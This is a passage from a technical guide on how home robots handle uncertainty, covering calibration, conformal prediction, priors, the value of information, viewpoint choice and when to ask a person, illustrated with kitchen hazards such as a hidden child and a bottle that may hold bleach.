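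A low average error can also hide a bias towards one answer. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B for yes-or-no judgements about whether two people discussing maps understood each other. When the model had map images, its calibration error was 0.06 to 0.09 where the right answer was yes and 0.40 to 0.52 where it was no. Splitting the results by right answer exaggerates the contrast, because even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident if testers pick out the cases it got wrong. Without the split, the error was about 0.17 to 0.19. A robot could have the same problem if its model tends to answer yes to "Is the floor clear?", because the floor usually is clear and the average error could therefore look low.

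A well-calibrated score may still not reflect the scene in front of the robot. If a child is behind the counter on 5% of trips, a program that always outputs "5%" is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which trips those are. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found signs of this problem in small models that state their confidence as a number from 0 to 10. When the ordinary model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence moved by no more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 78.5% of cases. The figure was 49% for a model trained to be better calibrated, and neither model's confidence fell systematically. Hiding all of a model's reasoning from it raised its confidence instead of lowering it. The tests were mostly mathematical problems with images, so the result may not carry over fully to hazards in kitchens.

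The training method that Yang and colleagues examined comes from *VL-Calibration* (2026). In that paper's analysis, most confident wrong answers came from objects or details the model had invented or misperceived. Zollo and Zemel reduced calibration error in vision-language-action models by rewording the instruction several ways and averaging the model's confidence across the versions. That should help when the wording causes the error, but every version still uses the same image of the counter.

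### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores into a decision with a known error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated. A builder could use it to choose a detector's confidence threshold:

1. Collect 99 images, each with one person in view, from kitchens like those where the robot will work. The detector must not have trained on them.
2. Run the detector and record the highest score it gives to a box around each person, or 0 if there is no box. Subtract that from 1. A large result means the detector did badly on that person.
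3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.
4. For an error rate of 10%, calculate (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. The 90th smallest result is the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.82.
5. In use, keep every box for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.82, which means every score of at least 0.18.

The detector will then report a new person at least 90% of the time, because the new person's result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, and 90 of those are at or below the cut-off. This holds even for a poor detector, but the threshold drops and false alarms multiply. If the detector draws no box for ten or more of the 99 people, the cut-off becomes 1 and the robot has to treat every spot as possibly occupied. The same procedure can produce a prediction set, such as "water or bleach", which a robot can use to decide whether to ask someone.

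Builders should check whether a method controls the rate of false alarms or the rate of misses. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that methods differ in this. Lower error rates also need more examples, at least 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

The 90% is an average over new people and over all the sets of 99 images the builder might have collected. With any particular set, the true rate may be lower. The mathematics in *Perceive With Confidence* implies that about one set in a hundred would give a rate below 82%. The builder can guard against this by choosing a stricter cut-off.

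The guarantee also doesn't apply to each group separately. If one person in ten is a child, the robot could miss every child and still report 90% of people. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that treat all situations as equally uncertain, and adjusts the cut-off to the context. A simpler remedy is to collect enough images of children to give them their own cut-off, then use the lower of the two cut-offs for everyone.

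Finally, the ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case could have been any one of the 100. A camera mounted lower than before, or a family that sits on the floor to eat, breaks that assumption. The robot can also break it, because changing the detector changes the robot's routes and therefore its views.

### A test on a walking robot

*Perceive With Confidence* handled the problem of changing routes by treating a whole room as one example. For each simulated room, the researchers found the least they had to extend the detector's boxes to cover every chair completely from every robot position in a fixed set. Because this distance depends on the worst view, it doesn't depend on which route the robot takes. To achieve this in 85% of new rooms, the robot had to extend its boxes by 0.73 metres. A version that averaged over views extended them by 0.02 metres.

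The team then ran a four-legged robot through 30 arrangements of real chairs in a room 8 metres square. With the larger boxes, it stayed safe in 90% of trials. With the smaller ones, it mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The larger boxes didn't block the robot for long, because it treated an area as occupied only if every view so far had marked it as occupied. This is valid when the guarantee covers all views of a room together, but if the guarantee fails in a room, this step can erase a real obstacle.

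Thirty arrangements are too few to confirm the 85% rate precisely, since a true rate of 75% could also produce 27 successes. Even if confirmed, a 15% failure rate would be far too high for a robot carrying a hot pan past a child, and a margin of 0.73 metres on each side would block the robot's way through many kitchens. The chairs were also stationary. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to obstacles represented as ellipsoids, enlarging each ellipsoid until it contains the whole obstacle at the chosen rate. Udupa and Fu (2026) observe in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* that when observations are intermittent or incomplete, such margins tend to grow until the robot becomes overcautious. If the robot has no box for a child, there is nothing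 to enlarge, so it has to rely on its prior for the floor behind the counter.

### Where the prior comes from

A home robot can base its prior on the time of day, who lives in the house and what is lying about. Suppose there are toys on the floor 60% of the time when a child is behind the counter and 20% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, finding toys raises the probability that a child is there from a prior of 5% to about 14%. Toys on the floor and a high chair at the table both suggest that a small child lives in the house, so counting them as independent evidence would repeat the mistake made with the ten images.

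The estimate depends heavily on the prior, which is a guess, so a figure like 1.1% is less precise than it looks. If no child is detected in an image, the chance that one is there is 0.2% with a prior of 1%, and 4.9% with a prior of 20%. But a robot that assumes the floor is empty whenever it detects nobody is also relying on a guess, and a worse one. Chen and colleagues ran their simulation 600 times for each value of the prior, with a pedestrian in every scenario.

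| Prior | Collisions | Average time to pass safely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The table shows the danger of a prior of 0, which Bayes' rule can't raise whatever the robot observes. It doesn't show that 0.8 is a good prior for a kitchen that is usually empty, because a high prior could hardly be wrong in this test.

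The builder often needs only a rough prior. If the robot should slow down whenever the chance that a child is present exceeds 1% after an image shows none, it should slow down for any prior above 4.7% with a full view, or above 1.6% with half the area hidden. Two people who put the prior at 10% and 30% would therefore both want the robot to slow down.

Records of past trips can replace some of the guesswork. If a child was behind the counter on 30 of 600 evening trips, 5% is a reasonable prior for an evening trip. Even a household without children needs a prior above zero, because children may visit and because a record of no children in 100 trips is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. If the record comes from the robot's own detector, the count will be too low because it leaves out the children the detector missed.

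Language models are another possible source of priors. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o multiple-choice questions about where objects such as toasters are usually kept, and turned the probabilities of its answers into priors. Combining these priors with a rule that similar objects tend to be near each other cut planning and execution time by 62.7% in simulation and 72.6% on a real robot. The method assumes that the toaster is in one of the listed places, so a version that estimates whether a child is present would need "nowhere in this room" as an option. A poor prior also does much less harm when the hidden object is a toaster than when it is a child. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could supply the prior for a hidden pedestrian, for example by giving a high probability when a bus has stopped at a crossing, but they have not tested this. Before relying on such a model,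 a builder could show it a few hundred recorded kitchen scenes and compare its probabilities with how often a child was there.

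## Deciding whether to look first

A robot that estimates a 5% chance that pouring a liquid will create a dangerous mixture can pour it, leave the bottle alone, or test the liquid first. A test takes time and may give the wrong answer. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from making an observation before choosing an action, so the test is worth doing only if that improvement outweighs the time it takes. In a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard worked out this value for a company bidding for a contract. He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal one unknown quantity, and calculated how much the company's expected profit would rise if it learned that quantity before bidding.

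For a robot that is trying to keep costs down, the calculation becomes

value of information = lowest expected cost without the observation − expected cost when the robot chooses after the observation

The second term averages over the results the robot might get, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula doesn't include the drawbacks of making the observation, so the robot compares them with the formula's result afterwards.

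### Testing the bottle

Suppose a robot loses 200 points for releasing chlorine and 4 for leaving the bottle full (both numbers are invented). If the chance of a dangerous mixture is 5%, pouring without a test loses 0.05 × 200 = 10 points on average, so a robot with no test should leave the bottle full. Pouring is the better choice only when that chance is below 4 ÷ 200, or 2%.

The robot in this example now has a test that gives a warning in 90% of dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and 5% of safe cases (its false-alarm rate). The table shows what happens over 2,000 such jobs.

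| Test result | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger | Better action | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 95 | 48.6% | Leave it | 185 × 4 = 740 |
| No warning | 10 | 1,805 | 0.55% | Pour | 10 × 200 = 2,000 |

With the test, the total loss is 2,740 points, or 1.37 per job. Without it, the loss was 4 points per job, so the test is worthwhile if running it adds less than 2.63 points per job. For a perfect test, that limit would be 3.8 points.

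The test raises the risk of a gas release in this kitchen. The robot would leave every bottle and never release gas if it had no test, but with the test it releases gas in 10 jobs out of 2,000. The expected loss still falls because the robot empties most of the bottles. If the chance of a dangerous mixture were 1%, a robot without the test would pour every bottle, and the same test would cut releases from 1% of jobs to 0.1%. Builders should check what a robot would do without a test before they advertise the test as a safety feature.

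With a sensitivity of 50%, the test is worth nothing. A job with no warning still has a 2.7% chance of ending in chlorine, which is above the 2% limit, so the robot leaves the bottle whatever the result. The break-even sensitivity, s, is the one at which pouring after no warning costs the same as leaving the bottle:

200 × 0.05 × (1 − s) = 4 × [0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.95 × 0.95]

This gives a sensitivity of about 63%. Below that, the robot shouldn't spend even a second on the test unless it can combine the result with something else.

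The test's value also depends on how likely the robot thought danger was beforehand. The 90% test is worth most, 3.33 points, when the chance of danger is 2% and the robot has no preference between pouring and leaving. It is worth nothing if that chance is below about 0.11% or above about 16%, because then no result would change what the robot does. A robot that puts the chance at 50% therefore gains nothing from this test, even though it is very uncertain.

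*SPARROW* (2026), a planner for robots whose routes are sometimes blocked, decides automatically whether to identify an obstacle first. Identifying it takes time but helps the robot predict how long the obstacle will stay there, so the planner skips the observation when the expected benefit doesn't justify the delay. On a simulated grid where some types of obstacle took minutes longer to clear than others, removing the option to observe raised the time to reach the goal by 57%. The full planner made only 2.9 observations per run and finished within 14.5 seconds of a version that was given the obstacle types without having to observe.

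### Looks that pay off only together

Two tests can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. Suppose the robot has two different tests for a dangerous mixture, each with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and they fail independently. If the robot pours only when neither test gives a warning, the chance that the mixture is dangerous when it pours is 1.4%, and the average loss per job falls by about 1 point, from 4 to about 3. A program that evaluated one test at a time would reject the first and never evaluate the second.

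The tiger problem, with its two doors and unreliable listening, shows the same effect if the agent can also walk away without penalty, which the original problem doesn't allow. Opening a door is never worthwhile after only one listen, so the agent would walk away whatever it heard, losing a point for no benefit. But if it listens twice and opens a door only when the results agree, it gains about 5 points on average, before subtracting the 2 points for listening.

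In the original problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two. The agent needs only a running count, not stored probabilities. When they lowered the accuracy of a listen from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five. By our calculation, the average number of listens then rises from fewer than 3 to about 15. An agent with such a weak sensor should keep listening only if every alternative is worse. If it could leave without penalty, it should do so at once, because it would lose about 15 points by listening and then gain only about 5 on average at the door.

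The value of learning two facts together can also differ from the sum of their separate values. In Howard's bidding example, learning the company's own costs is worth 1/96 of a unit of profit and learning the lowest rival bid is worth 27/96, but learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum. In the kitchen example, learning both facts is worth less than the sum. Chlorine forms only if the bottle contains bleach and the bucket contains acid. Suppose the chances are 20% and 25%, and independent, which gives the same 5% chance of chlorine as before. A perfect test of the bottle is worth 3.2 points and a perfect test of the bucket is worth 3.0, but the two together are worth only 3.8, because either test alone usually rules out the danger. The robot should therefore test the second container only if the first test doesn't rule it out.

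### Choosing a viewpoint

When something blocks its view, the robot also has to choose where to look from. Next-best-view planning generates possible camera positions, scores each one by what the camera would probably capture there, and sends the robot to the best one.

Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *OA-NBV*, built such a planner for a four-legged robot that has part of a person in view. The robot first estimates the whole body from the visible part and fits that estimate to its depth readings. It then samples 100 places on ground it can walk on, with ten camera angles at each, and calculates for every combination

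score = 0.03 × (share of the body inside the image) + 0.14 × (size of the body in the image) + 0.83 × (share of the body in the image that nothing blocks)

The weights came from a search over simulated scenes. The term for blocked views matters far more than the other two, which fits the finding that detectors do badly when a counter or car hides someone's legs.

The researchers compared this score with two others. One chose the view expected to remove the most uncertainty from a 3D occupancy map, and the other chose the view expected to reveal the most of the person's predicted full shape. A view succeeded if a detector found the person in the new image.

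| Setting | Map uncertainty | Predicted shape | OA-NBV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, indoors | 54.2% | 62.1% | 99.1% |
| Simulation, outdoors | 31.8% | 32.6% | 90.3% |
| Real robot, indoors | 10.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Real robot, outdoors | 13.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |

The simulation figures are the best rates from any of five successive moves, while the real robot made only one move. The real trials used a mannequin in three scenes per setting, with ten runs per scene from the same starting position, so the 30 trials behind each percentage vary much less than trials in 30 different kitchens would. The gaps are still too large to be due to chance in these scenes. On the real robot, all three methods chose from the same kind of reachable positions, so the gaps must come from how the methods scored those positions.

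Restricting the choice to reachable positions also helped. In a separate set of ten trials, the planner succeeded every time when it sampled positions on the ground and three times when it sampled them on spheres around the person. Five of the failures involved positions inside obstacles. A kitchen robot could make the same mistake by choosing a position occupied by the refrigerator.

This method would help when the child's shoe sticks out from behind the counter. It can't search for a child who is completely out of sight, because it has no body to score. Even when part of the body was visible, the better of two versions misplaced points on the body by an average of 23 cm in heavily cluttered simulations, so the robot should use the estimate to choose a view and not to steer the pan. The detector also sometimes failed in dim light, which stopped the process.

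For a fully hidden child, the robot can score a view by how much an image showing no one would lower the probability that someone is there. In the earlier example, such an image lowered the probability from 5% to 3.1% when it covered half the floor, and to 1.1% when it covered all of it. If the robot carries the pan past only when the probability is below 2%, the half view alone can't change its decision. That view may still be worth taking on the way to a position that shows the other half.

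### Uncertainty that matters for safety

Many planners score a view by the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is. For a yes-or-no fact with probability q,

entropy = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when q is 50%, and zero when the answer is certain. It does not account for consequences. If a closed cupboard is equally likely to hold plates or glasses, the entropy is 1 bit, while a 5% chance of a child behind the counter has an entropy of 0.29 bits. A robot designed only to reduce entropy would open the cupboard before checking behind the counter.

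One remedy is to measure uncertainty only about whether something will go wrong. Udupa and Fu designed a monitor that does this for a simulated robot carrying a chemical between laboratories while two other agents move about at random. The building is a network of 45 locations. At each of 30 steps, the monitor can switch on one of ten sensors or save its budget by using none. Each sensor covers a few locations and fails to detect what is there 15% of the time. A neural network learns to choose the sensor that leaves the least entropy about whether the robot will fail within the next k steps. Failure means colliding or visiting the laboratories in the wrong order.

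They graded the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, where 1 is a failure and 0 is anything else. Lower scores are better.

| Steps ahead | Random sensor choice | Trained monitor | Perfect knowledge of the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.080 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
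| 10 | 0.201 | 0.126 | 0.092 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The trained monitor closed roughly 70% to 75% of the gap between random choice and perfect knowledge, and its penalty for using sensors was 12% to 15% lower than with random choice. When sensor use was penalized more heavily, the monitor still predicted better than random choice, with a penalty about 73% lower.

Udupa and Fu didn't compare their monitor, which targets uncertainty about safety, with one that tries to reduce uncertainty about everything. Its gain over random choice may therefore come from choosing sensors sensibly rather than from targeting safety in particular. There are good reasons to expect targeting to help, but this table can't show how much.

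Entropy about failure also differs from the value of information. It is low whether the monitor's predicted probability of a crash is near zero or near one, and it counts a scald and a bumped chair leg equally, as one failure each. If a robot's options are known and can be given rough values, the robot should directly calculate the value of looking, and use entropy about failure when that calculation takes too long.

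### Looks that can do harm

A look can cause an accident as well as use up time or battery, the only downsides considered so far. Opening a bottle to test it, for example, can spill it. If a spill subtracts 200 points, the test worth 2.63 points stops being worthwhile once the chance of a spill reaches 1.3%, even before counting time.

Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, studied this trade-off for robots that explore places such as mines and damaged buildings, where the most informative path may also destroy the robot. The chance of losing the robot on a path is

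risk = 1 − Π (1 − bℓ)

where b is the believed probability of a hazard in each cell on the path, ℓ is the probability that the hazard would disable the robot, and Π multiplies the terms for all the cells. The planner subtracts a penalty from each path's information gain:

score = information gain − η × w(risk)

The number η sets how heavily risk counts, and w can make small risks count for more or less than their actual probability. In one setting of the formula, for example, a 1% risk counts as about 12%. When choosing between two paths, the planner switches from the more informative one to the safer one when η exceeds the difference in information divided by the difference in weighted risk. In large simulations, planning for information alone remained hard to beat on information gathered, but penalising risk could reduce the number of robots lost. Another version in the comparison put a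 fixed limit on risk instead of penalising it.

The risk in those simulations was to the robot. In a kitchen the risk is mostly to people, but the same switch occurs. In the earlier example, testing the bottle was worth 3.2 points and testing the bucket was worth 3.0. The bucket is already open, but the robot has to uncap the bottle either to test it or to pour from it. Testing the bucket first therefore avoids the uncapping only in the 25% of jobs where the test finds acid. The bucket becomes the better place to start once the chance of a 200-point accident during uncapping exceeds 0.4%.

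There seems to be little research on household versions of this problem, so a builder has to reason through each kind of look:

- **Opening:** the robot should first use every test that works with the cap on, and uncap the bottle upright, away from the stove and the bucket.
- **Tilting:** watching a liquid move shows roughly how thick it is, which won't separate bleach from water, so there is no reason to tilt an open bottle.
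- **Sniffing:** a gas sensor held over the bottle needs vapour to work, and anyone nearby breathes the same vapour.
- **Leaning past an edge:** the camera should pass the end of the counter before any other part of the robot does. If a gripper sticks out in front of the camera, it enters the hidden area first and could hit the child the robot is looking for.

Some physical tests are reversible: the robot can put things back as they were, whatever the result. It can lift the pan a centimetre to feel the weight and set it down again, or move a few drops from the bottle to a clean, empty dish and test them there. Pouring a little into the bucket to see whether gas appears is not reversible, because the robot can't take back the gas. Using a small sample also limits the harm if the robot is wrong about being able to undo the test.

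### Invented costs and unlisted hazards

Nobody knows exactly how many points of harm to assign to inhaling chlorine, but the decision often doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the penalty is 4 points for leaving the bottle and 1 point for running the 90% test, testing is the best choice for any harm between about 30 and 525 points. People whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of ten may therefore still agree about the test. If the harm were 10,000 points, however, the test would need a sensitivity above 99.3% to be of any use, so this robot should leave the bottle alone.

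Deciding who should choose the figure is harder. In a 1980 paper in the same collection, Howard argues that only the person at risk, or someone they have appointed, may ethically use such methods to decide on a risk to life. A two-year-old behind the counter has not appointed anyone. Howard and Matheson summarise a paper by D. L. Owen on hazardous products, which finds no rationale for cases in which people are exposed involuntarily and don't pay for the product, as is true of many bystanders. A builder can still calculate the value of looking, but should publish the costs it assumed so that others can dispute them, and should use the same cost for the same injury throughout the robot. Another paper in the collection found that using one value of life in every part of a nuclear design gives the highest level of safety.

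The calculation also depends on the accuracy of the robot's belief, and an overconfident robot skips looks that might have corrected that belief. If the robot puts the chance of a dangerous mixture at 0.1% when it is really 5%, it will value the 90% test at zero and pour. Even a warning wouldn't stop it, because it would calculate the chance of danger after a warning as only 1.8%.

In the extreme case, nobody has listed the hazard, so the robot gives it a prior probability of zero and calculates that looking for it has no value. Suppose the inventory lists bleach and acid but not white spirit, which is flammable. If a pH probe finds no acid or alkali in a container of white spirit, the robot has reason to treat the liquid as safe and pour it beside a lit stove.

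Adding an entry for "some other danger" helps a little. Suppose 1% of the bottles that are safe from chlorine are harmful in some way the test can't detect, with the same 200-point penalty. The 1% is also a guess, but it is safer than assuming zero. It lowers the value of the test from 2.63 to about 0.8. At about 1.5%, the value reaches zero and leaving the bottle becomes the better choice, even though the robot can't identify the danger.

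The entry can't specify what the robot should look for. Fixed rules partly make up for this. For example, the robot should never empty an unlabelled bottle near a flame, and it should always view the whole floor before carrying something hot. The robot will sometimes calculate that following these rules wastes time, but the rules are most useful when that calculation is wrong.

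## Deciding whether to ask a person

A robot should ask when somebody may remember the missing fact, and look when the fact can be seen in the scene. For example, the owner of an unlabelled bottle may remember filling it from the tap, which no camera angle can show. When a counter hides the floor, the robot should do both, because a parent upstairs knows whether a child is at home tonight but not whether the child is behind the counter now.

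The parent's answer also changes how much the robot needs to look. Suppose a child is at home on half the evenings, and is behind the counter on 10% of trips on those evenings, which gives the 5% average from earlier. If the parent says the child is at home, the prior doubles to 10%. If an image of the whole floor then shows no child, the chance that the child is behind the counter is still 2.2%, instead of 1.1%. A robot that carries the pan only when the chance is below 2% would need a second view.

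### What the robot assumes about the person

A robot that plans to ask needs a model of the person answering. Lauri and colleagues describe two models. In the first, the robot can learn the full state from a human by accepting a penalty. In the second, which is more realistic, the human's answers vary at random. *HARPS* (2021), a planning framework that treats a person as an extra sensor, assumes a fixed chance that the person responds and a fixed chance that the response is right. Asking carries a penalty even if nobody replies.

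In the earlier bottle example, the chance of a dangerous mixture was 5%, a chlorine release lost 200 points and leaving the bottle full lost 4. An answer from an owner who is right 95% of the time, whatever the bottle holds, raises the robot's average score by 3.12 points. If the owner responds to only 70% of questions, asking raises it by 2.18 points, so the robot should ask if the interruption loses fewer points than that.

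A single accuracy figure can be badly misleading, though. The table compares four invented owners.

| Owner | Right overall | Chance of danger after "it's safe" | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 5% of the time, whatever the bottle holds | 95% | 0.3% | 3.12 points |
| Always says "it's safe" | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| Recognises every safe bottle and half the dangerous ones | 97.5% | 2.6% | 0 |
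| Right 70% of the time, whatever the bottle holds | 70% | 2.2% | 0 |

Pouring is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is below 2%, so answers from the last three owners can't change the decision. The third owner is right more often than the first, but misses too many dangerous bottles. A builder therefore needs to estimate how often people recognise a hazard, separately from how often they are right overall.

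*HARPS* also assumes that a person is equally likely to respond in every state. But a parent at home may fail to answer because they are looking for a toddler, so silence can be weak evidence of danger.

### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo that many later systems build on. It decides whether to ask in four steps:

1. A language model receives a written description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
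2. The model sees the five options with letters and has to pick one letter. The probability it gives each letter is that action's score.
3. The robot keeps every action that scores above a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from example scenes, 400 in these experiments, in which people have marked the right action.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right action is not among them.

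The method scores letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length. In one simulated test, scoring sentences instead raised the share of tasks in which the robot asked a question from 79% to 100%. For tasks with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest score that the right action received at any step, so the target success rate applies to the whole task.

The table shows the results for real robots and for planning with two arms. The comparison rule adds actions in order of score until their combined score reaches a set level.

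| Test | Target | Right plan | Tasks with a question | Comparison rule | Right plan without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 67% | 81% | 62% |
| Sorting toy food by a person's tastes | 75% | 76% | 92% | 100% | 41% |
| Choosing which of two arms to use | 85% | 84% | 92% | – | – |

In simulation, with a target of 85%, the robot asked about 18% of instructions that used unusual names for objects, 69% of those with vague positions and 79% of those with vague numbers.

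The method largely met its targets in these tests, and it did so by asking a lot. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, as the planner, the rate of asking in the kitchen tasks rose from 67% to 86%. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would ask at home.

The target applies only to the plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee also holds only if the written description is complete and people answer correctly. In the sorting test, the object detector confused dark items such as the toy peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers kept them out of the same scene.

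### Later methods

Most follow-up work aims to reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a small language model with a penalty whenever the prediction set contained both the right action and another one. The model planned moves such as "turn left" and "pick up" in a simulated grid of coloured objects. The table gives the share of steps at which it needed help.

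| Target success rate | Ordinary extra training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| 95%, unfamiliar scenes | 11.7% | 6.0% |

The benefit almost disappears at a 96% target, and a task that could injure someone needs a higher target. At the 95% target, about half the missions still included at least one question to a person, because each mission has many steps. Before extra training, the model was confidently wrong on every test question. Conformal prediction compensated by setting the threshold so low that all six moves passed, so the robot needed help at every step.

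In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) criticise KnowNo for assuming that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Their system generates ten possible motions, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then scores the descriptions, along with "none of the above". If one motion remains in the prediction set, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and show it what to do.

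The next table gives the average share of each attempt that needed human intervention.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | Person watches and steps in | Robot asks when its policies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Put a nut on a peg, simulated | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

These figures count a spoken question as a single time step, so they measure physical effort better than they measure interruption. For ambiguous instructions, asking raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points over a version that trusted the model's first choice, or about three extra successes in the 20 such trials per task. Prompting the model to reason step by step first did not help, because it then classified nearly everything as ambiguous and often asked almost every time.

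Newer designs build the decision to ask into the robot's main model. *CollabVLA* (2025) is a vision-language-action model that outputs a yes-or-no signal for "ask a human" along with its motions. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) holds a multi-turn conversation before it moves, and was tested on 11 real-world tasks. Such designs are still needed, since *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimate how well they understand vague commands.

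*AmbiK* (2025), the most relevant test for a kitchen, contains 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks. Each pair has an ambiguous and a clear version of a task, and safety is one of the three types of ambiguity. Three conformal methods and two simpler ones generally did poorly on all three types.

### Why a confident planner does not ask about a hazard

KnowNo measures uncertainty about which action the user wants. Suppose the planner gives "pour the bottle into the bucket" a score of 0.93, "pour it into the sink" 0.04 and the other three options 0.01 each. With a threshold of 0.15, only the bucket option remains, so the robot pours without asking. The planner has correctly identified the action the user wants, but none of its options specifies what is in the bottle, so the possibility that it holds bleach doesn't affect the scores.

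A stricter target doesn't solve this. If the threshold fell to 0.03, the robot would ask "Bucket or sink?", the owner would say "bucket", and the robot would pour bleach into descaler, apparently with permission.

Ren and colleagues did include unsafe instructions. In one example, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, and a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. But this instruction is ambiguous as well as dangerous, and asking which bowl to use deals with both problems. If only the metal bowl were there, the instruction would be clear, and the robot would ask only if the planner recognised the danger of metal and gave a high enough score to some other option.

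*Introspective Planning* (2024) improves the measurement by reporting safety-critical scenes separately, including a rate for unsafe options in the prediction set. A low rate is useful evidence about how the planner handles hazards it can infer from the description, but it is little evidence about how it would handle a bottle described only as "clear liquid". A planner that has found a substitute for a missing object, like the shower in the test by Chakraborty and colleagues, also has no uncertainty left to trigger a question.

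One possible fix is to form the prediction set from the bottle's possible contents instead of the possible actions. But a guarantee that holds for 90% of all bottles can still fail for the few that hold bleach, just as a detector's guarantee can fail for children.

A safer design has a separate trigger for hazards. The planner lists what must be true for the next step to be harmless, such as "the bottle and the bucket will not react". An ordinary program compares that list with the blind-spot inventory and blocks the step if any assumption lacks support from a sensor reading or reliable answer. The inventory should supply the assumptions for known hazards even when the planner omits them. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists recent work that revises plans against explicit assumptions, so the idea is close to current practice.

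### What a question costs

A robot's question is more disruptive when it is badly timed. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either during a task or at a natural break. Interruptions during the task significantly increased completion time, errors, discomfort and anxiety. A parent who is chopping vegetables could make a dangerous mistake while answering the robot.

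People disagree about when they want questions. In *EgoAsk* (2026), participants taught a household system about their belongings while tidying. One enjoyed chatting while working, but another found the many detailed questions "a bit disruptive". A third had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about an earlier one. Some preferred to answer afterwards. These are individual comments, so they don't show which preference is most common.

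A robot must ask about bleach before it pours, but it can often ask well before the job starts. It could ask about unlabelled bottles when the owner puts the shopping away, and at the start of the evening it could ask who is staying in the house. One *EgoAsk* participant wanted a way to pause questions when busy. If a robot offers this, it should postpone any job that depends on the answer and never treat the pause as permission to go ahead.

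Frequent questions may also teach people to say yes without thinking. If only 5% of the robot's questions concern a real danger, 19 out of 20 will seem unnecessary to the owner. The robot experiments above didn't measure this effect, but an owner who used to check each bottle could gradually start saying "it's safe" every time. The robot couldn't use those answers to identify the dangerous bottles, even though its records would show 95% accuracy. If the robot asked the owner to label each bottle after answering, it would at least not have to ask about the same bottle next week.

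Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous when something is hot. A bottle can stand on the counter all afternoon, but food in a pan over a lit burner can catch fire while the robot waits. The robot should settle any questions about its route before the food is ready, or turn off the burner before asking.

### Wording the question

Ren and colleagues turned prediction sets into ordinary questions, such as whether the person likes peanut butter. That works for preferences. A question about a hazard has to give the person enough information to notice a mistake:

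- **Name the hazard.** "Is this okay?" doesn't tell the owner to think about gas.
- **Give the evidence.** The owner should know that the robot can't identify the liquid, and what it has or hasn't tested.
- **State the default.** The owner should know what the robot will do if nobody answers.
- **Ask for the fact, not for permission.** "What is in it?" can't be answered with an automatic yes.

For the bottle, the robot could say:

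> "I haven't emptied the unlabelled bottle by the sink because it could contain bleach, and there may be descaler in the bucket. Mixing them makes poisonous gas. The liquid is clear and I haven't tested it. What's in the bottle, and how do you know? I'll leave it closed unless you're sure."

The last part of the question matters because people often answer with a guess. The robot should treat different replies differently:

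| Reply | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| "Water. I filled it from the tap this morning." | Pours, if its other checks agree |
| "Water, I think." | Tests the liquid or leaves it |
| "Bleach." | Leaves it closed and suggests a label |
| "Just pour it." | Asks once more what is in it, then leaves it |
| No reply | Leaves it closed and reports that the job isn't done |

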